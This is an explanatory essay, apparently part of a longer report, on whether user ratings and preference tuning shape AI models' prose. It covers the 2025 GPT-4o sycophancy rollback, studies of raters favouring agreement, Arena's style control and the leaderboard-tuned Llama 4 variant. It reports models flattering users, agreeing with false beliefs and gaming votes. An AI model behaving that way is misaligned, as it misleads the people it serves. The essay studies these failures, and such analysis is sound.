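Readers might also adapt. Physics arXiv Blog suggests that practice could help if the problem is unfamiliarity, but that very dense text will eventually exceed working memory. People might therefore get used to "calendar it" sooner than to a sentence whose verb comes 20 words after its subject. A reading test comparing daily Claude users with people who have never used it would show how much practice helps.

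### A pressure that opposes raters' taste for length

Raters and reward models tend to favour longer answers, so preference tuning is unlikely to push models to save tokens. Clark and colleagues therefore argue that the dense style more plausibly comes from verifiable rewards. If they are right, users did not choose the style, and their preferences may even have limited it.

The argument is weaker than it looks, because an answer can be both long and dense. Raters who like length might also like an answer that fits more facts into each sentence. Opus 5's answers are an example. Anthropic says they run longer than those of earlier Opus models, and in the coding sessions Opus 5 was the only model whose replies reached the researchers' length limit. These replies were among those that programmers found too compressed. A penalty on total length should have made them shorter, unless it applied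 mainly to the model's reasoning and the terse style carried over into its answers.

None of these studies asked users to choose between a dense answer and a plainer one with the same content.

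## A live test that misled: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

In one well-documented case, users' reactions helped change how a model wrote. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It had done well in a live test, but it flattered people so heavily that OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company published two explanations, and reporters later interviewed its staff.

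### From thumbs-up to release

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores ChatGPT's answers with several rewards, some for correctness or safety and others for whether users like them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also changed ChatGPT's memory and added fresher data.

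Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it alone, but OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI has not published the real numbers, so the ones here are made up. Suppose the main reward scores a flattering answer 0.2 points below a plain one, while the thumbs reward scores it 0.6 points above. If the thumbs reward makes up 10% of the total, the flattering answer scores 0.12 lower overall, and training discourages flattery. If it makes up 30%, the flattering answer scores 0.04 higher, and training encourages flattery. As with reward models, training can turn a small advantage in the score into a strong habit.

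OpenAI's engineers built many versions of the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that staff chose a handful with the best results for intelligence and safety, then tested them on some ChatGPT users. A version staff called HH performed best. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily.

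HH also did well on most offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of questions. But none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve a release measured sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

OpenAI says some staff who had spent time talking to the model felt that its behaviour was slightly off. It says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, partly because some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to prolong conversations and praise users, and set up a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy. In both accounts, managers released the update because the test users had liked it.

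Complaints began immediately. When one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". Late on April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### Why the live test looked good

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come only from users who choose to click. Suppose 40% of users enjoy a compliment and 60% find it mildly annoying. If 3% of the first group click thumbs-up and 1% of the second click thumbs-down, 10,000 answers containing the compliment will produce 120 thumbs-up and 60 thumbs-down. The compliment gets twice as many good ratings as bad ones, although most users dislike it.

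The live test was a poor check on this problem because OpenAI's tests also use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A model trained to get thumbs-up ratings will probably get more of them in a test, whether or not its answers have improved. Return visits are also ambiguous, since people may come back for useful answers, for the praise, or because the model keeps giving them a reason to continue the conversation.

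A rating of one answer is also a poor guide to how the user will feel after many compliments. OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

Fatigue probably isn't the whole explanation, because the complaints started within days. The people who complained may have had different tastes from the test group. Users may also have enjoyed compliments less once they saw online that ChatGPT was praising other people just as lavishly. OpenAI hasn't said how many people disliked the update, and the people who complained were self-selected, as were those who gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

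OpenAI's measures also don't show whether people understood an answer. This gap matters more for technical explanations than for compliments, because a programmer may give an explanation a thumbs-up and not discover until much later that they misunderstood it.

### How much the thumbs data explains

OpenAI changed several things at once and has not published a comparison with a version trained without the thumbs reward. It says only that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and "likely" amplified the shift. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that staff who examined HH reached the firmer conclusion that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

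The version OpenAI restored, called GG, was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had complained that "the last couple of" updates made ChatGPT too flattering and annoying, and GG was one of them. So the new reward can't have caused all the flattery. Thumbs data may still have contributed to GG's flattery, because OpenAI describes such feedback as a normal part of teaching its models.

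Even with these gaps, this is good evidence that users' reactions can shape a model's manner, in this case towards flattery. OpenAI used those reactions first as a reward in training and then as a reason to release the result. But this isn't evidence that users' reactions produced ornate phrasing or invented terms. OpenAI mentioned neither in its explanations, and didn't say what the testers disliked about the tone and style. People also have an obvious reason to like compliments, which are about them, and that reason doesn't apply to a term such as "honesty gate".

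### Do raters prefer agreement?

Researchers at Anthropic had studied the risk two years earlier in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). They took 15,000 pairs of answers that crowd workers had compared for the company and had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and whether the answer matched the user's beliefs. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected the workers' choices if the others stayed the same.

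Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer won. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, and the workers also favoured truthful answers.

The team then tested the reward model used to train Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user's mistake above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. That comparison was lopsided, because the researchers had picked the most convincing of 4,096 agreeing answers and set it against an unexplained correction. When the correction included an explanation, it usually scored higher, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

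Crowd workers also usually preferred the explained correction, though less reliably when the misconception was difficult. They didn't hold the misconception themselves and weren't allowed to look anything up, so this part of the study shows that a well-written falsehood can fool a rater. It doesn't show that people like to hear their own opinions repeated.

Some forms of sycophancy increased while Claude 2 was learning from the reward model. But Sharma and colleagues note that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when this stage began, so its original training text and example answers probably contributed, and users' or raters' choices were at most part of the cause.

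Later research suggests that the preference for agreement depends heavily on who is judging. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) analysed three collections of human choices: those of the Anthropic crowd workers, votes by visitors to Arena, and choices by people in five countries from the Community Alignment collection. A language model scored how strongly each answer agreed with the user.

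| | Anthropic's crowd workers | Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer agreed more | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both agreed equally | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer agreed less | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in the first two collections and 52% in the third. Some of this is reasonable, since an answer should agree with a user who is right. Cases where the user made a mistaken claim about morals or relationships are more revealing. In these cases, the preferred answer on Arena was the more agreeable one 23.4 percentage points more often than it was the less agreeable one. The difference was only 3.4 points for Anthropic's crowd workers and slightly reversed in Community Alignment.

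Among the three groups, Arena's voters most resemble the people who rate ChatGPT with a thumbs up or down, because both are users reacting to answers in an open product. Their choices make OpenAI's explanation more plausible. The researchers did not train a model on any of these choices, so they could not measure how much flattery training on each group's choices would produce.

They did show that flattery can increase without any human votes, so a flattering model doesn't prove that users rewarded flattery. They had a Claude model write grading instructions for 20 desirable qualities, chosen because an AI judge was likely to confuse them with agreement. The instructions for "social harmony", for example, rewarded answers that avoided contentious corrections even when the user was wrong. They then trained a small Llama model using an AI judge that followed these instructions. The model wrongly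 agreed with users in 39.9% of tests on average, compared with 36.9% when the judge had been told to favour the opposite qualities. The effect was small, but it appeared for all 20 qualities.

Users may also fail to recognise flattery. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes earlier research in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased. People who mistake agreement for fairness will reward it even if they would say they dislike flattery.

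### "You're absolutely right!"

In 2025, Claude Code users had a similar complaint about the phrase "You're absolutely right!" Jadhav describes a bug report from July in which Claude Code asked whether to remove some code. The user replied "Yes please," and Claude Code answered with the phrase, even though the user hadn't made a claim. By September, someone had set up a website that counted how often Claude used the phrase each day.

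Jadhav blames raters' preference for agreement, citing the study by Sharma and colleagues. That is plausible, but they studied whether answers matched people's beliefs and did not test this phrase or any other stock opener. Raters might have rewarded agreement in substance, and the phrase might have become common because it often appeared in the answers they preferred. Claude could also have learned it from example answers. Anthropic would need to check its training records, as OpenAI did for "goblin", to tell these possibilities apart.

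On September 29, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 and said its training had targeted sycophancy. By the new year, users were complaining about other words instead. Jadhav acknowledges that this doesn't prove the new model ended the habit. If it did, users' complaints helped remove a phrase that users' or raters' choices may have encouraged.

### What companies have disclosed about testing style

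After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI started to measure sycophancy directly. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes how the company scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. In a random sample of answers from early live tests, sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o in answers to free users and 75% less common in answers to paying users. OpenAI measured the answers themselves, so the result didn't depend on whether users noticed or liked the sycophancy.

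Within days of releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI announced that it was making the model "warmer and friendlier" because people had found it too formal. It promised small touches such as "Good question" and said that internal tests had found no rise in sycophancy, according to the announcement quoted in BGR's *AI Personality Changes*. Wu and colleagues later counted a very similar opener, "That's a great question!", as a verbal tic. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

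OpenAI continued to adjust ChatGPT's manner in 2026. The table draws on OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* and its announcements *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) and *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Change | Evidence given for the change in style |
|---|---|---|
| January 22 | More conversational default personality | None |
| February 10 | More measured tone | None |
| March 3 | Fewer phrases such as "Stop. Take a breath." | User feedback, without figures |
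| March 16 | Fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…" | None |
| May 5 | Shorter answers with fewer emojis and follow-up questions | Sample answers, without figures |
| May 28 | Easier to read, with fewer bullet-heavy answers | None |

OpenAI does publish measurements of other qualities, such as the percentage reductions in factual errors in its announcements of March 3 and May 5. It also experiments on users. In January it shortened the time some models spend thinking because it had "observed users prefer faster responses". It may well have run similar tests on tone without publishing them.

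The release notes contain one result about clarity. In June 2025, expert reviewers consistently rated the reasoning model o3-pro clearer than o3. But reviewers can judge an explanation clear without checking that they have understood it, and OpenAI doesn't say whether wording contributed to the difference.

*Grok 4.1* (2025), from Elon Musk's company xAI, describes a larger test. Over two weeks, users of xAI's chatbot made blind comparisons between the new model and the old one, and they preferred the new one 64.78% of the time. xAI had worked on the model's helpfulness and accuracy as well as its style and personality, so we can't tell from the votes how much users liked the style. The company had used AI models as judges to train these qualities, and it doesn't say whether users' votes also affected the training.

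Both Grok versions used figures of speech in xAI's example replies to someone missing their cat. The old reply used the phrase "a piece of your heart" to describe the loss, and the new one used "hits in waves" to describe grief, so a user who preferred the new reply wasn't choosing metaphor over plain language.

None of these disclosures reports a test of invented terms or of metaphor in technical explanations, and Anthropic's advice against mannered prose doesn't cite one. Companies could at least count invented terms the way OpenAI measured sycophancy, by scoring a sample of real answers for undefined terms.

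## Blind comparisons: which style do readers choose?

xAI's users compared two versions of one company's chatbot. Arena, the public voting site that used to be called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, collects similar votes on models from many companies. It has also tried to separate what voters think of an answer's style from what they think of its content. Other researchers have given people unlabelled stories, poems and forum answers and asked which they preferred.

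### How Arena adjusts its ratings for style

Arena turns votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry formula, which reward models also use. A model's rating therefore reflects everything voters like about its answers, including their length and layout. In August 2024 LMSYS (2024), the research group behind the site, introduced an adjustment called style control. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang explain the problem in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* with two imaginary models. One gives accurate but terse answers, while the other is less accurate but writes long, "flowery" answers with attractive formatting. If voters prefer the second model, its rating alone doesn't show why.

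Style control predicts each vote from the two models' ratings and from the difference in style between the two answers. With length as the only feature, the formula is:

> ln(odds that A wins) = rating of A − rating of B + γ × (tokens in A − tokens in B) / (tokens in A + tokens in B)

The weight that voters seem to give to length is called γ (gamma). The regression divides the difference in length by the two answers' combined length, so 20 extra tokens count for a lot if the other answer has 20 tokens and very little if it has 500. It estimates γ from thousands of votes by checking whether longer answers win more often than the models' ratings alone would predict.

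Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes. Its odds are 1.5, and the logarithm of 1.5 is about 0.41. If A's answers have 300 tokens and B's have 100, the length term is 0.5. With γ at 0.6, length explains 0.3 of the 0.41, and the remaining 0.11 means that A would win only about 53% of votes if the answers were equally long. (These numbers are made up.)

When Arena controlled for length and for the number of headings, bold passages and lists, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose, and on difficult questions it tied for first place with the latest ChatGPT version of GPT-4o. Length had a much larger effect than the three layout features.

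The adjustment doesn't separate useful length from padding. A longer answer may win because it shows the steps of a calculation, and the regression would still attribute that win to a preference for length. Lambert describes a 2024 model, Starling Beta, that climbed ten places on Arena after preference tuning made its answers longer, and he thinks the extra length was useful to voters. Li and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and say they hope to run randomised trials.

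### Llama 4 and the taste for cheerful answers

In 2025 Meta submitted a version of Llama 4 Maverick to Arena that was chattier than the one it released. According to Surge AI, Meta had tuned this version to top the leaderboard. When a user asked it what time it was, it gave several bulleted options with bold text and emojis but didn't answer the question. Surge sells human ratings to AI companies, so it has a commercial reason to criticise Arena, which is a free alternative. One odd answer also doesn't show how the model usually behaved.

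In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues (2025) extended style control to emojis and emotional tone, using a Gemini model to sort conversations into five categories from very negative to very positive. After the adjustment, the experimental Llama 4 model and Grok 3 dropped in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose. Arena reports that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative. Even very negative answers beat them 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the model to insult them for fun.

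If Surge is right about Meta's aims, voters' tastes influenced how this model wrote, because Meta tuned it to do more of what won votes. But the resulting style was cheerful and full of lists, unlike the terse, metaphorical style that programmers complained about in Claude. A model can be enthusiastic in plain words, and it can use a metaphor such as "the cache is a witness" without sounding cheerful.

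Arena's published controls don't cover metaphors or invented terms. The rival ranking described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) adjusts for length, layout and loading time, but not for these features either. Arena could add them fairly easily. A language model could count the metaphors and undefined terms in Arena's public conversations, much as Gemini classified their tone, and the regression would then estimate a γ for each. These estimates would have the same weakness as the one for length, since answers with many undefined terms may also be more expert, but they would be the first large-scale evidence on whether these features gain or lose votes for an answer.

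Even a slight preference could matter to a company competing for first place. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found that removing a very small fraction of votes, chosen for their influence on the ranking, could change the order of the top models. A flourish that wins a few extra votes might therefore decide which model leads, even if most voters don't notice it.

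### Trained writers and general readers disagree

Arena's voters judge answers to questions, and many of them care about accuracy, so prose is easier to study in fiction. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes to imitate 50 well-known authors, including Margaret Atwood and Han Kang, in passages of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, which included 20 sample excerpts and a detailed account of what should happen in the passage.

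Readers saw a human passage and an AI passage without labels and chose the better-written one. In a separate task, they also saw the author's original and chose the passage that better captured its style. The readers were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated people from the United States and United Kingdom.

For a second round, the researchers trained separate copies of GPT-4o on the complete works of 30 of the authors. The table shows how often readers chose the AI passage.

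| Readers | Question | Models given instructions only | GPT-4o trained on the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Which is better written? | 27% | 58% |
| Trained writers | Which is closer to the author's style? | 29% | 74% |
| General readers | Which is better written? | 57% | 70% |
| General readers | Which is closer to the author's style? | 51% | 80% |

The first-round percentages come from converting the paper's odds ratios, which make the disagreement look larger. For trained writers' judgements of quality, the paper reports a ratio of 0.13 and describes it as a six- to eightfold preference for human text. But this ratio divides the odds that the AI passage wins by the odds that the human passage wins, so it is the square of the ordinary odds. Trained writers chose the human passage a little under three times as often as the AI one.

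General readers slightly favoured the AI passages overall (57%), but they often disagreed about the same pair. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, the trained writers scored 0.41 for their first-round judgements of quality and the general readers only 0.08. A company that trained a model on the general readers' majority choices could give everyone a style that many of those readers had voted against.

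The second round is evidence against the idea that general readers wanted the recognisable AI style. An automatic detector flagged 97% of the AI passages in the first round and only 3% in the second, so the extra training had removed most of what made the text recognisable. If general readers had been choosing AI passages for those features, they should have chosen them less often in the second round, but their preference for the AI passages grew from 57% to 70%. This doesn't prove that readers disliked the old style, because the new models may also have improved in other ways, such as how they handled a scene.

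In the first round, trained writers less often chose passages that the detector rated as more AI-like. Clichés explained about 16% of that effect. General readers did not choose such passages less often.

Training in writing may not be the only reason the groups differed. Each trained writer made about 51 judgements on average, and each general reader about 18, so the writers had more chances to notice a model's habits and grow tired of them. The writers had also written the human passages, so they may have shared tastes with the other writers whose work they judged. The experiment used only fiction, not technical explanations, and its models were from 2024.

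### Poems, a newspaper quiz and forum answers

In 2024, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery found that non-expert readers could prefer AI poetry. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicion in book reviews, reports that their participants correctly identified whether a person or an AI had written a poem 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. They rated the AI poems higher for rhythm and beauty. Porter and Machery suggested that the AI poems were simpler and therefore easier for non-experts to understand. If so, the readers preferred plainer poems, and that preference would not encourage a model to use more obscure metaphors.

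In March 2026 the New York Times published a quiz that asked readers to choose between human and AI passages, and 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI text. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite this in a later revision of their paper as independent support for their findings. But the quiz had only five pairs of passages, and mleddy (2026), in *AI or Humans?*, describes choosing the human passage in three of them. The result is less reliable than the number of readers makes it look, because a different five pairs could easily have moved the average below 50%.

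The Times also took the unusual step of having an AI choose each piece of human writing and then write its own version. The blogger mleddy thought some of the human samples were not especially good and that readers of modern American poetry would recognise one immediately. Read, in *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, calls the quiz "a deeply defective experiment" but accepts that most people would probably think well-prompted AI writing reads better.

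*Too Good to Be Real?* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) has much more data on everyday answers, with 1.17 million from Reddit, Quora and the Chinese site Zhihu. It compares each answer's votes only with those for other answers to the same question, because a popular question brings extra votes to all its answers. A language model scored the answers for explicit reasoning, emotional appeal, and expression, which covers memorable phrasing and rhetorical effect.

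Answers with more votes tended to score higher on emotional appeal and expression, and slightly lower on explicit reasoning. This is some of the best support for the idea that users like ornate phrasing. But a joke or a blunt sentence can be as memorable as a metaphor, and people may vote for an answer because they share its opinion.

The researchers also asked chat models to write answers that would attract different numbers of votes. When asked for answers that would get more votes, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step explanations, although real voters seemed to care more about emotion and expression. So if training on users' choices did teach these models that readers like ornate wording, it didn't show in the answers they wrote to attract votes.

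Zhang and colleagues then had a model find and rewrite overexplained passages in the AI answers. People chose the revised answers over human-written ones in 67.4% of comparisons, even though they more often judged the human-written ones to be the work of a person.

Readers don't always prefer the AI version. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), they preferred human translations to AI ones, and more often favoured the human versions' word choice and dialogue. Two translations of the same passage should tell the same story, so content affects readers' choices less here than when they compare two forum answers. But translators also follow the original author's style, so the result may not apply to text that a model writes from scratch.

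### A preferred text may not be a clearer one

In all these experiments, people said which text they liked or thought was better. Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, came closer to testing clarity. They had GPT-3.5 improve passages from language-technology papers published in 2022, with instructions such as "Please polish the following text". Twenty researchers in the field then compared a total of 200 pairs of original and polished passages.

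Overall, the researchers rated the polished versions as more understandable and more exciting, although some also made negative comments about language models. The polished texts in the wider study used longer and more complex words and a less varied vocabulary. The researchers knew the subject, so they probably had no trouble with words like "utilize". The polishing may also have corrected grammar or improved the order of the sentences, and readers could have welcomed those changes whatever they thought of the vocabulary.

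These readers were also experts, but unlike the trained writers who judged the first round of fiction, they leaned towards the AI versions. Experts in a subject may prefer a different style from experts in prose. A programmer who reads Claude's explanations is usually a subject expert, so the trained writers' dislike of AI fiction is weak evidence about what programmers want.

The experiment measured whether the text seemed clear, but a smooth paragraph can leave a reader confident and still unable to explain the method. *Style Over Substance*, a 2025 study, reports a related problem with accuracy. Answers with factual errors received better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. The researchers tried to fix this by having each quality rated separately, which significantly improved language models' ratings, especially on accuracy, but did not significantly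 improve crowd workers' ratings.

News reports sometimes treat a readability score as a measure of understanding. *Diese Schwäche bremst selbst die beste KI aus* (2026), in the Austrian newspaper Heute, says a new study shows that many users fail to understand AI's answers. Its picture caption mentions the Wortliga readability scale, which suggests that the study is one by SISTRIX, a search analytics company, and Wortliga, a content-marketing firm.

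According to PPC Land (2026), the companies scored 2,112 business texts by Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT on Wortliga's 100-point scale for readability and quality. The average was 44.1, well below the 60 the companies consider acceptable. Claude averaged 47.7, Gemini 46.8 and ChatGPT 37.7. These scores don't measure how many users failed to understand the texts.

In the study, scores for the same model ranged from 1 to 96 depending on the prompt, and a bureaucratic prompt produced text that was hard to read. Some difficult wording may therefore come from a model matching the user's language, whether or not readers prefer difficult answers. Telling the models to "write clearly" raised the readability part of the score to 79.4, but the texts lost detail. A reader might reject such a text because of the missing detail, so a fair test of style has to keep the facts the same.

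The experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues came closest to doing this for jargon, and readers chose the version with jargon in only about a fifth of pairs. But nobody tested what readers had learned from either version. Researchers could test invented terms with the same method, by having programmers rewrite real explanations by Claude in ordinary words without changing the facts, then giving each participant one version at random. Participants would rate the explanation and then answer questions about it, such as how long a customer might keep seeing an old price. A second experiment could change only the metaphors. If one version got higher ratings but readers of the other answered more questions correctly, a company would know it couldn't rely on ratings to make explanations clearer.

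### Why didn't authors already write like this?

cmart objects to the user-preference explanation, arguing that if readers liked Claude's short, punchy sentences and startling images, centuries of competition between authors should already have made such writing common. This objection doesn't depend on any experiment.

Preference tuning may amplify a slight preference among readers. If 60% of readers like a flourish and 40% don't, some authors will write for each group, but tuning a chat model on the same preferences can make it use the flourish in nearly every answer. The historical record could therefore look mixed even if a small majority had always liked the style.

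Published writing also reflects the tastes of editors and critics, who decide which books reach the public. If they resemble the trained writers in the fiction experiment, they may have rejected work that general readers would have enjoyed. Their tastes can't explain everything, because popular fiction and newspapers have always had to please a wide audience.

Book buyers also choose more slowly than people who compare two answers on a screen. Advertisements and headlines are a better historical comparison, because people decide at a glance whether to read on. Copywriters and headline writers have long relied on short sentences and surprising images. So existing writing does contain something like Claude's voice, in places where the writer needs to catch a reader's attention quickly.

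People can also enjoy a style once and tire of it later, a risk that OpenAI acknowledged after the GPT-4o update. A reader tired of one novelist's metaphors can switch to another author, but a programmer may read the same model's explanations all day. Repeated exposure seems to change what readers notice. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites research in which people who used language models every day for writing identified AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy, while most people do little better than chance.

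Readers can recognise a style without disliking it. None of these comparisons had readers use one style for weeks, so they don't show whether preferences change over time. A company could test this by randomly giving some users a plainer version of the same model for a month and asking about the writing on the first and last days. If users preferred the ornate version at first and the plainer one later, both cmart and the people who trust the votes would be partly right.

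These answers make it more plausible that users' choices encouraged metaphors and punchy sentences, but they are less convincing for invented terms. A startling image can attract attention even if it means little, but an undefined term gets in the way of someone who has to follow a manual. Some academics and management writers invent many terms and still find readers, but they usually define them, if only so that others will adopt them. Terms like "honesty gate", which appear once without a definition, are rare in writing that people chose to read.
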